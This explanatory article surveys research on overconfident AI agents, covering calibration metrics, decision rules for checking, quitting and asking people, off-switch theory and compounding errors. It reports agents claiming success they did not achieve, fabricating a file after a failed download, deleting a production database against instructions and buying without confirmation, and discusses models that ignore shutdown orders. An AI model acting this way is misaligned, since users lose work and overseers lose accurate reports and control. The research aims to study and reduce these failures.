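# AI agents that trust their own plans too much: how overconfidence compounds in multi-step autonomous tasks

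## What it means for an agent to trust its plan too much

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools. It runs code, edits files or sends requests, reads the results and chooses its next step, often dozens of times in one task. Each choice rests on an estimate, stated or implied, of whether the plan is working. An agent is overconfident when those estimates are higher than its actual success rate. Chatbots are overconfident too, but a person usually reads their answers before anything happens. An agent repeatedly acts on its own estimates, and each step builds on the one before.

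### A one-line repair

Open Library, an online book catalogue, needed its search function to also return the identifier that links a book to Project Runeberg, a digital library of Nordic literature. A coding agent wrote a one-line patch that added the identifier to the fields the search fetches by default, and submitted it as finished work. A reviewing agent built on the same model compared the line with the surrounding ones, found it plausible and estimated an 85% chance of success.

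The patch failed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) also gave it to a reviewer told to look for bugs. That reviewer noticed that a later function, which assembles each search result, left out the new field, so the program would fetch the identifier and then drop it.

If that diagnosis is right, a check could have exposed the error at several points. Before the edit, a trace of an existing identifier from the search index to the finished response would have led to the function that assembles results. After the edit, one trial search would have returned a record with no identifier. A short test for the missing field would also have caught the problem before the patch went in.

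A few terms recur in research on such cases. The trajectory is the full record of one attempt: the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. The plan is the course of action the agent is following, whether or not it is written out. A check is any action meant to find out whether earlier work is right, such as running a test or reading back a database record. A silent error, such as the dropped identifier, is a mistake that produces no error message, so later steps build on it. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) points out that in a long trajectory, the failure that causes a wrong answer may occur many steps earlier.

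### Measuring confidence

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and states its chance of success before each one. The figures here are invented.

| Task | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | success |
| 2 | 95% | success |
| 3 | 90% | success |
| 4 | 85% | failure |
| 5 | 80% | success |
| 6 | 75% | failure |
| 7 | 75% | failure |
| 8 | 70% | failure |
| 9 | 70% | failure |
| 10 | 65% | failure |

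Overconfidence is the average predicted chance of success minus the actual success rate, when the difference is positive. The ten predictions average 80% and four of the ten tasks succeeded, so this agent is overconfident by 40 percentage points. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) use the same calculation in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, as do Kaddour and colleagues. Both groups found that predicted success rates were well above actual ones.

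An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate at every level of confidence as well as on average. For example, about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80% should succeed. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into confidence bands and averages the absolute gap between mean confidence and success rate in each band, weighted by the number of tasks. In the table, the three tasks rated 90% or higher average 93% and all succeed, a gap of about 7 points. The two in the eighties average 82.5% and one succeeds, a gap of 32.5 points. The remaining five average 71% and none succeeds, a gap of 71 points. The weighted average is 0.44, where 0 would be perfect. This is higher than the overconfidence of 0.40 because ECE adds the slight underestimate in the top band to the total error, whereas in the overconfidence figure it offsets some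 of the overestimates. ECE also depends on the choice of bands, and it would fall to 0.40 if all ten tasks were in one band.

Discrimination is how well the estimates rank successes above failures, regardless of their size. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures it as the chance that a random success received higher confidence than a random failure. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs, and the success has the higher confidence in all except task 5 against task 4, so the AUROC is 23/24, or 0.96. Guessing would give 0.5. This agent's percentages are far off but still very useful, because someone who knew this pattern could accept whatever it rates at 90% or more and inspect the rest.

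An agent with the same ten outcomes that estimates a 40% chance of success every time has zero overconfidence and zero ECE, but nobody could use its estimates to decide which tasks to inspect. Its AUROC is 0.5 under the common convention that a tie earns half a point. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that gives ties no points, so the same agent would score 0. This difference matters for models that answer "100%" to almost everything. The Brier score, which averages the squared distance between each estimate and the outcome (1 or 0), combines calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. This agent scores 0.24, better than the previous agent's 0.33, even though its estimates cannot rank the tasks at all.

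Real models show the same split between calibration and discrimination. When Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex review finished patches, its estimates had an ECE of 0.42 and an AUROC of 0.58. Platt scaling, which passes the estimates through a fitted curve, cut the ECE to 0.01 but kept the estimates in the same order, so the ranking stayed barely better than chance. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably, but discrimination on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, had not, and in some of the newest models it had become worse. Poor discrimination is the bigger problem for anyone who wants to run agents unattended, because recalibration can correct estimates that are uniformly too high but cannot make them separate good work from bad.

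### From "I know" to "I succeed"

The idea of asking a language model about its own competence predates agents. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2022) defines two quantities. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being correct. P(IK), for "probability that I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated without reference to any particular answer. To train the model to estimate P(IK), the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, marked them right or wrong, and taught an added output of the model to predict the result.

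The estimates were well calibrated on trivia. P(IK) also ranked arithmetic questions well, with an AUROC of 0.93, even though the training had not covered arithmetic, but its Brier score was a mediocre 0.19. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training lowered the Brier score to 0.04. P(IK) also changed with the information in the prompt. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, adding the relevant encyclopedia article raised P(IK) from 18% to 78%.

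It is harder to tell whether P(IK) measures self-knowledge or only the question's difficulty. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different training data on questions that only one of them could answer. Each gave higher estimates on the questions that it alone got right, but only by about six points, which suggests that difficulty accounted for a good part of the signal.

Kaddour and colleagues applied the idea to agents as P(IS), the "probability that I succeed." This is the chance that an agent built on a given model completes a task, given the information available at the time of the estimate. That information may be the task description alone, a partial trajectory or a finished patch, so one attempt can yield several estimates. A separate agent on the same model makes the estimate, as with the 85% for the Open Library patch, and its estimate may differ from the working agent's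 own. Barkan and colleagues instead asked the working agent itself after every tool call.

### Other explanations for a wrong "done"

A failed task with a cheerful closing message is weak evidence of overconfidence. The agent may lack the skill. If it had estimated a 25% chance of success, tried because the user asked, and failed, the failure would reflect poor coding rather than poor judgement. The agent may have wrongly believed that it had succeeded, which would be overconfidence. But it may also have reported a success it did not believe in, or described its doubts fairly to a person who relied on the work anyway.

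| What went wrong | Estimate when asked neutrally | Report to the user | Observation that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks the skill | Low | Admits doubt or failure | It fails on repeated attempts, and its estimates match its success rate |
| The agent wrongly believes it succeeded | High | Claims success | It accepts a bet that penalises failure, and lowers its estimate when shown a failing test |
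| The agent reports success without believing it | Low | Claims success | The trajectory contains a failure that the agent concealed or papered over |
| A person trusts the agent too much | Low or moderate | Conveys the doubt | The person saw the warning and relied on the work anyway |

The causes can also combine. Rabanser and colleagues note that poor calibration leads users to over-trust an agent, so it matters whether the user had a well-calibrated confidence estimate to rely on.

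Everything in the second column assumes that we can find out what a model believes, and that "belief" is a sensible word for it. Smolin and Wilder (2026) test this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in medicine, a social deduction game and social science. For each case, they inferred a single number, the model's supposed degree of belief, and tested whether it could predict answers that had not been used to infer it. For the most capable models, the number ranked those answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, and the probabilities that models stated outright were fairly good measurements of it. No case involved a model judging its own work, so applying the result to agents requires the reasonable assumption that it also holds when they do.

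*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) draws the clearest distinction between error and dishonesty. It defines inaccuracy as holding a false belief, and lying as making a statement that departs from the speaker's belief in order to get the receiver to accept it as true. To find out what a model believes, the researchers ask it about the same fact several times without pressure. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief about that fact. The equivalent for an agent would be to ask it neutrally, outside its conversation with the user, whether the task is complete.

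Much research on agents uses looser definitions. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) defines a false success as a claim of completion that the state of the system contradicts, whether or not the agent believes the claim. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception in agents, counts goal-directed misstatements that conflict with either the agent's information or the state of its environment. A misstatement that conflicts only with the environment could be an honest mistake, so classifying it as deception depends on showing that it was directed at a goal.

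An agent's trajectory sometimes helps show whether it took a failure into account when it reported success. In a case from *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota during a Gmail clean-up, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. The record contained evidence of the failure, but this does not prove that the model took it into account when writing the report. Fabrication is stronger evidence. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent that, after a failed download, invented the file's contents, saved them and reported success. The invented file is hard to explain except as a response to the failure.

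Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, trained a detector on the internal activations of one model, Qwen3-14B, during tasks with a built-in obstacle such as a broken tool. The detector separated runs that would end in honest reports from runs that would end in deception with an AUROC of about 0.90, using only activations from at least several steps before the agent committed itself. But since every task contained an obstacle, the detector may have picked up a tendency to improvise around failures rather than a belief that the task had failed.

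### What agents do with their estimates

Overconfidence causes harm when it leads an agent to skip checks, persist with a failing plan, take drastic steps without asking or claim success. Rabanser and colleagues cite two well-known examples of drastic steps: Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Neither incident shows how confident the agent was beforehand. The other behaviours can also have causes besides overconfidence. A tight limit on steps discourages checks, and an instruction to keep trying makes an agent persist even if it judges its chances accurately.

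Studies disagree about how closely models' actions follow their own estimates of success. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The models accepted or declined contracts roughly rationally given their own probabilities, but they chose badly because those probabilities were too high. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports nearly the reverse. Its models could often state their uncertainty accurately, but even under severe penalties they acted as if mistakes hardly mattered. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), on play under hidden information, also found that a model's chosen move need not match its stated belief.

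In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment in which one model, gpt-oss-20b, navigated a grid with a key and a locked door. They measured how much expected value each move lost compared with the best move available under the model's own estimated beliefs and preferences. The loss was substantial, though it shrank after the model had reasoned. In three illustrative failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but moved that way anyway, so better calibration would not have helped in those cases.

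The contract experiment comes closest to an agent's situation because its questions were about the models' own coding ability. Still, these results conflict, which is reason enough to measure both a model's stated beliefs and its actions rather than infer one from the other.

That limits what each kind of evidence can establish. Experiments that ask agents for probabilities come closest to measuring belief, but stated confidence is not always the best predictor of failure. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that agreement among repeated runs flagged failures better than stated confidence did, in three models on 100 questions, although it misses tasks on which an agent makes the same mistake every time. Experiments on long tasks can plant an early error and record whether the agent notices, which shows how it behaves under known conditions. Audits of benchmark runs can catch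 false reports by comparing the agent's final report with its trajectory and the state of the system, but they cannot necessarily show whether the agent believed the report. Logs and incidents from real use show behaviour when something is at stake, but an incident that reaches the press does not show how often similar runs end well. Trials of remedies can help identify causes. If lowering an agent's estimate of its chance of success makes it check more, the estimate was probably part of the cause, whereas a compulsory test can improve results whatever the agent believed.

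## Theory: how a wrong estimate leads to skipped checks and compounding errors

Without a compulsory test, an agent has to decide for itself when to check its work, when to abandon a plan and when to ask a person. Each decision depends on how likely the agent thinks it is that something has gone wrong. Decision theory gives a simple rule for each, and the rules show how much damage a wrong estimate can do even when the agent applies them perfectly. In the coding-contract experiment, models came fairly close to reasoning this way, since their choices roughly fitted their stated probabilities. The examples in this section use invented figures in arbitrary units.

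### When a check pays

Suppose an agent has finished a step and could test the result before moving on. The test costs time and computing power. It brings a benefit only if the step contains an error, the test catches it, and the error would otherwise have done damage. A check therefore pays when

(chance of an error) × (chance that the check catches it) × (loss if the error is missed) > cost of the check.

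Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 5% chance of a silent error. A check takes 1 unit of work and catches and repairs 80% of errors, and every error that gets through adds 50 units. Each check therefore saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 50 = 2 units, twice the work it takes. But if the agent believes its error rate is 1%, it expects the check to save only 0.01 × 0.8 × 50 = 0.4 units, so it skips it. The calculation is the same at every step, so the agent skips all 20 checks.

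The chance of finishing without an error is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Checking every step would leave errors in only 1% of steps and raise the chance to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The agent skipped these checks, believing its chance was already about 82% without them.

Overconfidence does more harm than excessive doubt when the stakes are high. A needless check wastes only the resources it uses, while the loss from skipping a necessary one grows with the damage an error can do. In the example, the break-even error rate is 2.5%, but if a missed error caused a loss of 5,000 instead of 50, checking would be worthwhile at any error rate above 0.025%. Even the agent that estimates a 1% error rate would then check. Overconfidence leads to skipped checks only when it pushes the estimated error rate below the break-even rate, and an agent that also underestimates the possible damage sets the break-even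 rate too high.

Skipping a check is sometimes the right choice. If the only available test caught 20% of errors, it would be worth 0.5 at the true error rate, so a well-calibrated agent would skip it too. An agent can also be overconfident about the check itself. If it rereads its own code and assumes that this catches 80% of errors when it actually catches 20%, it will check diligently and still miss most of its errors.

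The rule also treats the loss from each error as separate. In many tasks a single error ruins the whole result, so the value of one check depends on how many other steps are checked. Suppose a task with any errors left in it loses 50 in total, however many there are. Checking one step is worth only about 0.75 if the other 19 go unchecked, because an error in one of them will probably ruin the task anyway. If the other 19 are all checked, checking the last one is worth about 1.65. Checking every step would gain about 23 and use up 20, but an agent that considers its checks one at a time could reject them all, even with the right error rate.

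### When to give up

For a plan that is already under way, the question is whether finishing it is worth what it will still cost. An agent should continue if

(chance of success) × (reward) > cost still to come.

If an agent must spend another 40 to earn a reward of 100, it breaks even at a 40% chance of success. An agent that believes its chance is 77% expects to gain 37 by continuing. If its true chance is 22%, continuing loses 18 on average.

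The rule does not include what the agent has already spent. This separates overconfidence from escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. The two look alike from the outside because the agent persists in both cases. But an agent that persists only because it believes the 77% figure would stop if it accepted the true one, while an agent trying to justify past spending might continue anyway.

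Besides finishing or quitting, the agent could first run a diagnostic test that costs 10 and reveals for certain whether the plan can work. At the true 22% chance of success, the test is worth running. If the plan can work, the agent spends a further 40 to earn 100, and otherwise it quits. Testing first is therefore worth 0.22 × 60 − 10 = 3.2, compared with 0 for quitting and −18 for pressing on. The overconfident agent, which puts the chance of success at 77%, values testing first at 0.77 × 60 − 10 = 36.2. That is slightly less than the 37 it expects from going straight ahead, so it skips the test that would have corrected it. More generally, an agent that overestimates its plan's chance of success also places too little value on information that could show the plan won't work.

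### When to ask a person

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when a machine has a reason to let a person overrule it. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a human to allow it or press the off switch. The action has a value U to the human, and switching off has a value of zero. The human knows U. The robot tries to maximise U but has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

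If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action only when U is positive, so the robot can expect E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average over its beliefs. If it decides alone, it will act when the average value is positive and switch itself off otherwise, which gives max(E[U], 0). The value of deferring is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

For example, an agent might be about to delete a folder that looks unused. The deletion has a 90% chance of helping, with a value of 10, and a 10% chance of destroying something important, with a value of −60. Deleting without asking is worth 9 − 6 = 3 on average. Asking first is worth 9, because the person would block a harmful deletion, so asking adds 6. An agent that estimates the chance of harm at 1% expects 9.3 from deleting without asking and 9.9 from asking, a difference of only 0.6. If interrupting someone has a value of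 −1, that agent deletes the folder without asking.

In both cases, the value of asking is the chance of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. The rule for when to ask is the same as the rule for when to check, except that a person does the checking.

The value of deferring can fall quickly as the agent becomes surer. If its beliefs about U follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, deferring is worth 0.83. Halving the standard deviation to 5 cuts that to 0.04, and the value is zero when the agent is certain.

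An agent that is certain its action is right is indifferent to being overruled by a perfectly rational human. If the human can make mistakes, the agent has a reason to avoid asking. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. At the true odds, asking about the folder still adds 5.25. But an agent that is certain the deletion is safe expects to lose 0.5 by asking, because the person could only change the outcome by mistakenly vetoing the deletion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. An overconfident agent treats a competent adult the same way.

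Making agents as uncertain as possible would not solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the robot's uncertainty and found that the robot was most useful to the human when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave the robot more reason to defer but lowered the value it produced, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### What can go wrong with deferring

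The off-switch result depends on the human choosing well and the robot having sound beliefs. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) examined both conditions in a model where a human gives a series of orders and the robot infers from them what the human wants. They proved that complete obedience is the best policy only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model of the situation can do better by sometimes disobeying.

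The advantage can vanish when the robot's model is wrong. In simulations, robots whose model left out some of the things the human cared about obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than if they had followed every order. Robots whose model included irrelevant considerations obeyed more than necessary but still did better than by always obeying. An agent makes the first, more dangerous mistake if, for example, it doesn't know that another team reads from a database table. It then can't account for the risk of breaking that team's work, however carefully it weighs the risks it knows about.

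Milli and colleagues also proposed a way to detect the problem. The robot obeys its first ten orders while it works out how often its own model would have led it to follow an opening order. If that rate is not close to 100%, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. This robot did better than the ordinary one when its model had gaps, and just as well when it had none.

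A robot can be quite uncertain and still see no reason to defer. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has flipped a sign in the system's reward function, so that it calculates the risky action as worth either 2 or 54. A system with this error does not know which value is correct, but both are positive, so it takes the risky action and ignores an order to shut down. In the off-switch formula, uncertainty gives the agent a reason to defer only if it thinks U might be negative.

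The disaster happens in 5% of cases, and its loss of 50 makes the human lose on average. Carey shows that a hard-coded shutdown command, which the system obeys regardless of what it calculates, makes the game worth playing again, with an expected value of 0.9. This safeguard also fails if the faulty system can avoid the situation in which the command works.

Those examples concern what people want, which they usually know better than a machine does. An agent's doubts are often about facts, such as whether a script will run, and the agent may know more about those. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent with private information is sometimes right not to ask, even when the person is perfectly rational. In one example, the person knows which of two operating systems the computer runs, and the agent knows which one its file-deletion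 code was written for. Running modern code on the old system crashes the computer, while running old code on the new system only fails to delete the files. The pair score 1 on average if the agent always asks, and 1.75 if it runs the old code at once and asks only about the modern code.

An overconfident agent could use this result to justify acting alone, but the 1.75 depends on the agent reading the code correctly. If it mistakes each type for the other at the same rate, the advantage over always asking disappears once it is wrong 37.5% of the time. An agent that overestimates its accuracy would keep acting alone past that point. The result also depends on how little the agent and the person can tell each other. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, the person can safely make the decision. A request for approval is therefore much more useful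 if it includes the evidence.

Other critics question whether uncertainty is enough. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that an agent might not value learning at all, and that even one that does might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the human as only partly rational and concludes that uncertainty is then necessary for the robot to leave its off switch alone. These results are compatible, since uncertainty can be necessary without being sufficient. Making an overconfident agent less certain therefore gives it a reason to ask a human but doesn't guarantee that it will.

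### Multiplying the steps

The 36% in the checking example is 0.95 to the 20th power. The same multiplication turns a small error in the agent's estimate for each step into a large error in its estimate for the whole task. This table compares the success rate an agent expects when it believes each step has a 1% chance of failing with its actual success rate when the true chance is 5%.

| Steps | Believed chance of success | True chance of success | Overconfidence, in percentage points |
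|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 4 |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 18 |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 46 |
| 40 | 67% | 13% | 54 |
| 100 | 37% | 1% | 36 |

The gap is widest at about 40 steps, then narrows only because the agent's estimate also falls towards zero. Agents that estimate their chances on the whole task directly, rather than by multiplying per-step estimates, may not follow this pattern.

The multiplication is valid only if every step must succeed and each step's chance of failure is the same whatever happened before. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that something close to this holds for real agents, using data from METR, a research organisation that measures agents by their time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing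 for every minute of human work in a task, which statisticians call a constant hazard rate. The 50% time horizon is then a half-life, because the agent's success rate halves each time the task gets longer by that amount.

Under the half-life model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. High reliability is possible only on much shorter tasks. The 90% time horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error.

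Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were not good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He cautioned that the fit was rough and might not hold for other kinds of task.

### Why steps are not independent

The most obvious way to limit this compounding is to correct errors. If an agent with a 5% error rate per step later notices and repairs half of its errors, its chance of finishing 20 steps with no uncorrected errors rises from 36% to 60%. Ord saw a possible sign of such correction in people. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was more than 20%. They may have been better at correcting mistakes, although Ord noted that mixing people of different abilities would produce the same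 pattern.

Error rates also differ between tasks, so averages can mislead. Suppose half of all tasks have an error rate of 1% per step and the other half 9%. The average success rate over 20 steps is 48%, compared with 36% if every task had the average error rate of 5%. Of the runs that reach the end without an error, 84% are on the easy tasks, and the average error rate at the next step for all surviving runs is about 2.3%. Agents seem to become more reliable as they go along because most runs on the hard tasks have already failed, even though the error rate on each task hasn't changed.

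In February 2026, Ord withdrew his half-life hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis of METR's data. The analysis used the Weibull distribution, which has a parameter, k, that describes how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. For every agent, k was below 1, mostly around 0.6. For people, it was about 0.37.

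A lower k raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks but lowers it on short ones. For an agent with a 50% time horizon of ten hours, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, whereas a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about half a minute. The type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that horizons at this level of reliability are deeply uncertain, yet these are the horizons someone needs to know before leaving an agent unattended.

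Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves cannot show whether the hazard falls within a task. Unless a curve is unusually steep, it is compatible with hazards that fall, stay level or rise during each task, as the mixture of easy and hard tasks illustrates. No curve of either type, however precisely measured, can rule out a rising hazard.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard within each task is constant or rising. If it is constant, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that a single run succeeds on a task twice as long. If it rises, a single run on the doubled task is less likely to succeed, so the chance that both runs succeed matches that of a single run on a task less than twice as long.

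On METR's public data, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the comparison suggested a rising hazard. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and it disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. Compounding errors would produce a rising hazard, but the same result would appear if a task's difficulty for an agent grew faster than the time a person needs for it. Because Zhao's study is a single-author preprint whose assumptions cannot be verified from the data, its firmer conclusion is the negative one, that the time-horizon data do not show agents becoming less likely to fail as a task goes on. To find out whether they become more likely to fail, researchers would need to observe the same task at several lengths.

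Zhao also cites an earlier finding that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were unanimous, all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. An agent's success therefore seems to depend more on whether it can do that particular task at all than on its luck at each step. After a failure, another attempt by the same agent is less likely to succeed than the multiplication would suggest.

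Because tasks differ, an agent also needs to tell easy tasks from hard ones to know where checking is worthwhile. With the earlier figures, a check has a gross benefit of 0.4 per step on the easy tasks and 3.6 on the hard ones. An agent that is calibrated only on average, knowing just its overall error rate of 5%, would check every step, for a net gain of 1.0 per step. An agent that could also discriminate between the two kinds of task would check only the hard ones and raise the net gain to 1.3.

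Errors can also cluster within a single run, partly because of self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes once its context contains some of its own. If 100 runs of 20 steps contain 100 errors in total, independent errors would affect about 64 runs, but errors that came in groups of four would affect only 25. Assuming independence and using the average error rate would then underestimate the agent's chance of success. Extrapolating from early steps can overestimate it. If an agent fails at 2% of its first ten steps and 8% of the next ten, extrapolating from the first half would give a 67% chance of success, when the true chance is 35%.

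No single formula covers all of this. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict an agent's reliability over many steps. The multiplication is still a useful baseline, because departures from it suggest recovery, clustering or a mixture of tasks.

### How confidence compounds

So far the errors have accumulated while the agent's estimate of its error rate stayed fixed. But the agent's confidence can also compound, even if it is not overconfident about any single step.

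The chance that a trajectory is still correct after a given step is the chance that it was correct before, multiplied by the chance that the new step is right. An agent that treats its earlier results as facts in effect sets the first of these numbers to 1. If it correctly estimates that it makes an error in 5% of steps, it will report 95% confidence at step 20, even though the chance that all 20 steps are right is about 36%.

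If an end-to-end test of the finished work catches 80% of failures and a failed task means a loss of 50 units, the test is worth about 26 units. An agent that considers only its latest step would value it at only 2.

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) calls the process a "Spiral of Hallucination". When an agent acts on a doubtful conclusion, it usually records the conclusion without the doubt, then bases its next step on that record. For example, an agent that guesses a column holds prices in dollars may, three steps later, treat its guess as a fact about the data, even if the guess was wrong.

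An agent can become more overconfident when a run goes smoothly. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an early step went wrong, and the agent assumes that any such error would have a 20% chance of showing up at each later step. After ten uneventful steps, it would correctly calculate from that assumption that the chance of an error has dropped to about 4%. But if the error is silent, those ten steps provide no evidence about whether it occurred. The chance is still 30%, and the agent's estimate is too low because it overestimated how visible its mistakes are.

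An agent's confidence at a single step can therefore be a poor guide to whether it will complete the whole task. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ReAct, a standard design in which an agent alternates between reasoning and acting. When they used the agent's confidence at its last step as the estimate for the whole task, the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and actual success rate) was 0.31 on simulated household tasks and 0.34 in a simulated online shop. Using the confidence at its least confident step reduced the errors only slightly, to 0.26 and 0.33. These errors are large, but this measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

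Their proposed system stores each step's confidence and the reasons for any doubt in the agent's memory, so later steps can use them. It also makes the agent reconsider an action when its stated confidence falls below a threshold, typically 0.8 or higher. Such a threshold has the same weakness as the checking rule. It can direct effort to steps where the agent states low confidence, but it will never catch an error made with high stated confidence.

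## Experiments that ask agents how likely they are to succeed

The usefulness of a confidence threshold depends on how accurate the agent's estimates are. Researchers test this by asking an agent for its chance of success, letting it attempt the task and comparing the estimate with the result. Barkan and colleagues ran three such experiments in 2025. In early 2026, Kaddour and colleagues asked agents for estimates before, during and after the same task. Both groups found overconfidence almost everywhere, but they disagree about how confidence changes as an agent works.

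### Predictions on short tasks

Barkan and colleagues' simplest experiment used 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, each of which a model can answer in one step. They tested Llama models from Meta, GPT models from OpenAI and Claude models from Anthropic, all released between 2024 and November 2025. Each model estimated its chance of solving a task in one attempt, then made the attempt in a separate conversation. The prompt warned models that failing a task they had claimed they could solve would have serious consequences, but it did not tell them to avoid overconfidence.

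The researchers switched off hidden reasoning in the models that had it, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting whether it would succeed. For reasoning models, the results therefore reflect performance without the feature that most improves their work.

Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. More capable models were not generally better at estimating their success rate or ranking the tasks. Within the Claude family, though, overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest model to the strongest, but most Claude models ranked the tasks less accurately than several GPT and Llama models.

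### Betting on their own work

Each model could win or lose a dollar on each coding contract, so these predictions had consequences. It received nine offers in a row, and for each one it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. Earlier offers, submissions and results stayed in the model's context, and the prompt urged it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

The researchers built the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each model went through all 512 (2⁹) possible nine-contract sequences of the two kinds, so a run of failures did not help predict the next contract. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn an average of $4.50 per sequence. GPT-5.1 (November 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) came out after the researchers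 had built the set, and received a slightly modified version. The set excluded tasks that only some of the original models had solved, which probably made good and bad contracts easier to tell apart than they would be in ordinary work.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 (October 2024) learned to accept fewer offers. By the fifth contract it accepted about half of them, the ideal rate, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 (April 2025) hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 (February 2025) also became much more profitable, but Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) did worse than all of the Sonnets. Every model remained overconfident, with an average estimate above 50% even at the ninth contract.

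Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it began to use its ranking of the contracts, although the ranking itself did not improve. Suppose a model can complete 50 of 100 contracts, and the 50 it rates highest include 35 of those. If it accepts only the top half, it earns 35 − 15 = 20 dollars. If its estimates are so high that it accepts all 100, it makes no use of its ranking and earns 50 − 50 = 0 dollars.

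The bets also show whether a model's choices follow the probabilities it states. If they do, those probabilities measure something that guides its behaviour, and a bad choice suggests a bad estimate rather than a bad decision rule. The theory of when an agent should check, quit or ask a person assumes that its choices follow its stated probabilities.

To test the connection, Barkan and colleagues grouped each model's decisions by how much it had won or lost so far. Within each group, they found the confidence level that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds reproduced nearly all of the decisions.

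The thresholds also show each model's attitude to risk. A model that maximized average profit would accept any contract it rated above 50%. If a model with no winnings accepts only contracts it rates above 70%, it is indifferent at exactly 70%, so 0.7 times the value of gaining a dollar equals 0.3 times the harm of losing one. A lost dollar therefore counts about 2.3 times as much as a gained one. All of the models were risk-averse in this sense, which helps explain why a small drop in Sonnet 3.5's estimates caused a large drop in the number of contracts it accepted. Most models were less cautious once they had lost more than two dollars, which slightly resembles how people gamble to win back their losses.

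The models' consistent thresholds are the evidence that they decided roughly rationally. Barkan and colleagues add that the implied value each model places on its winnings rises as they grow, as it should for a rational agent, but their method guarantees that result. Their formula sets p × (value of the next dollar) equal to (1 − p) × (value of the last one), where p is the threshold, so if one value is positive, the other must be too.

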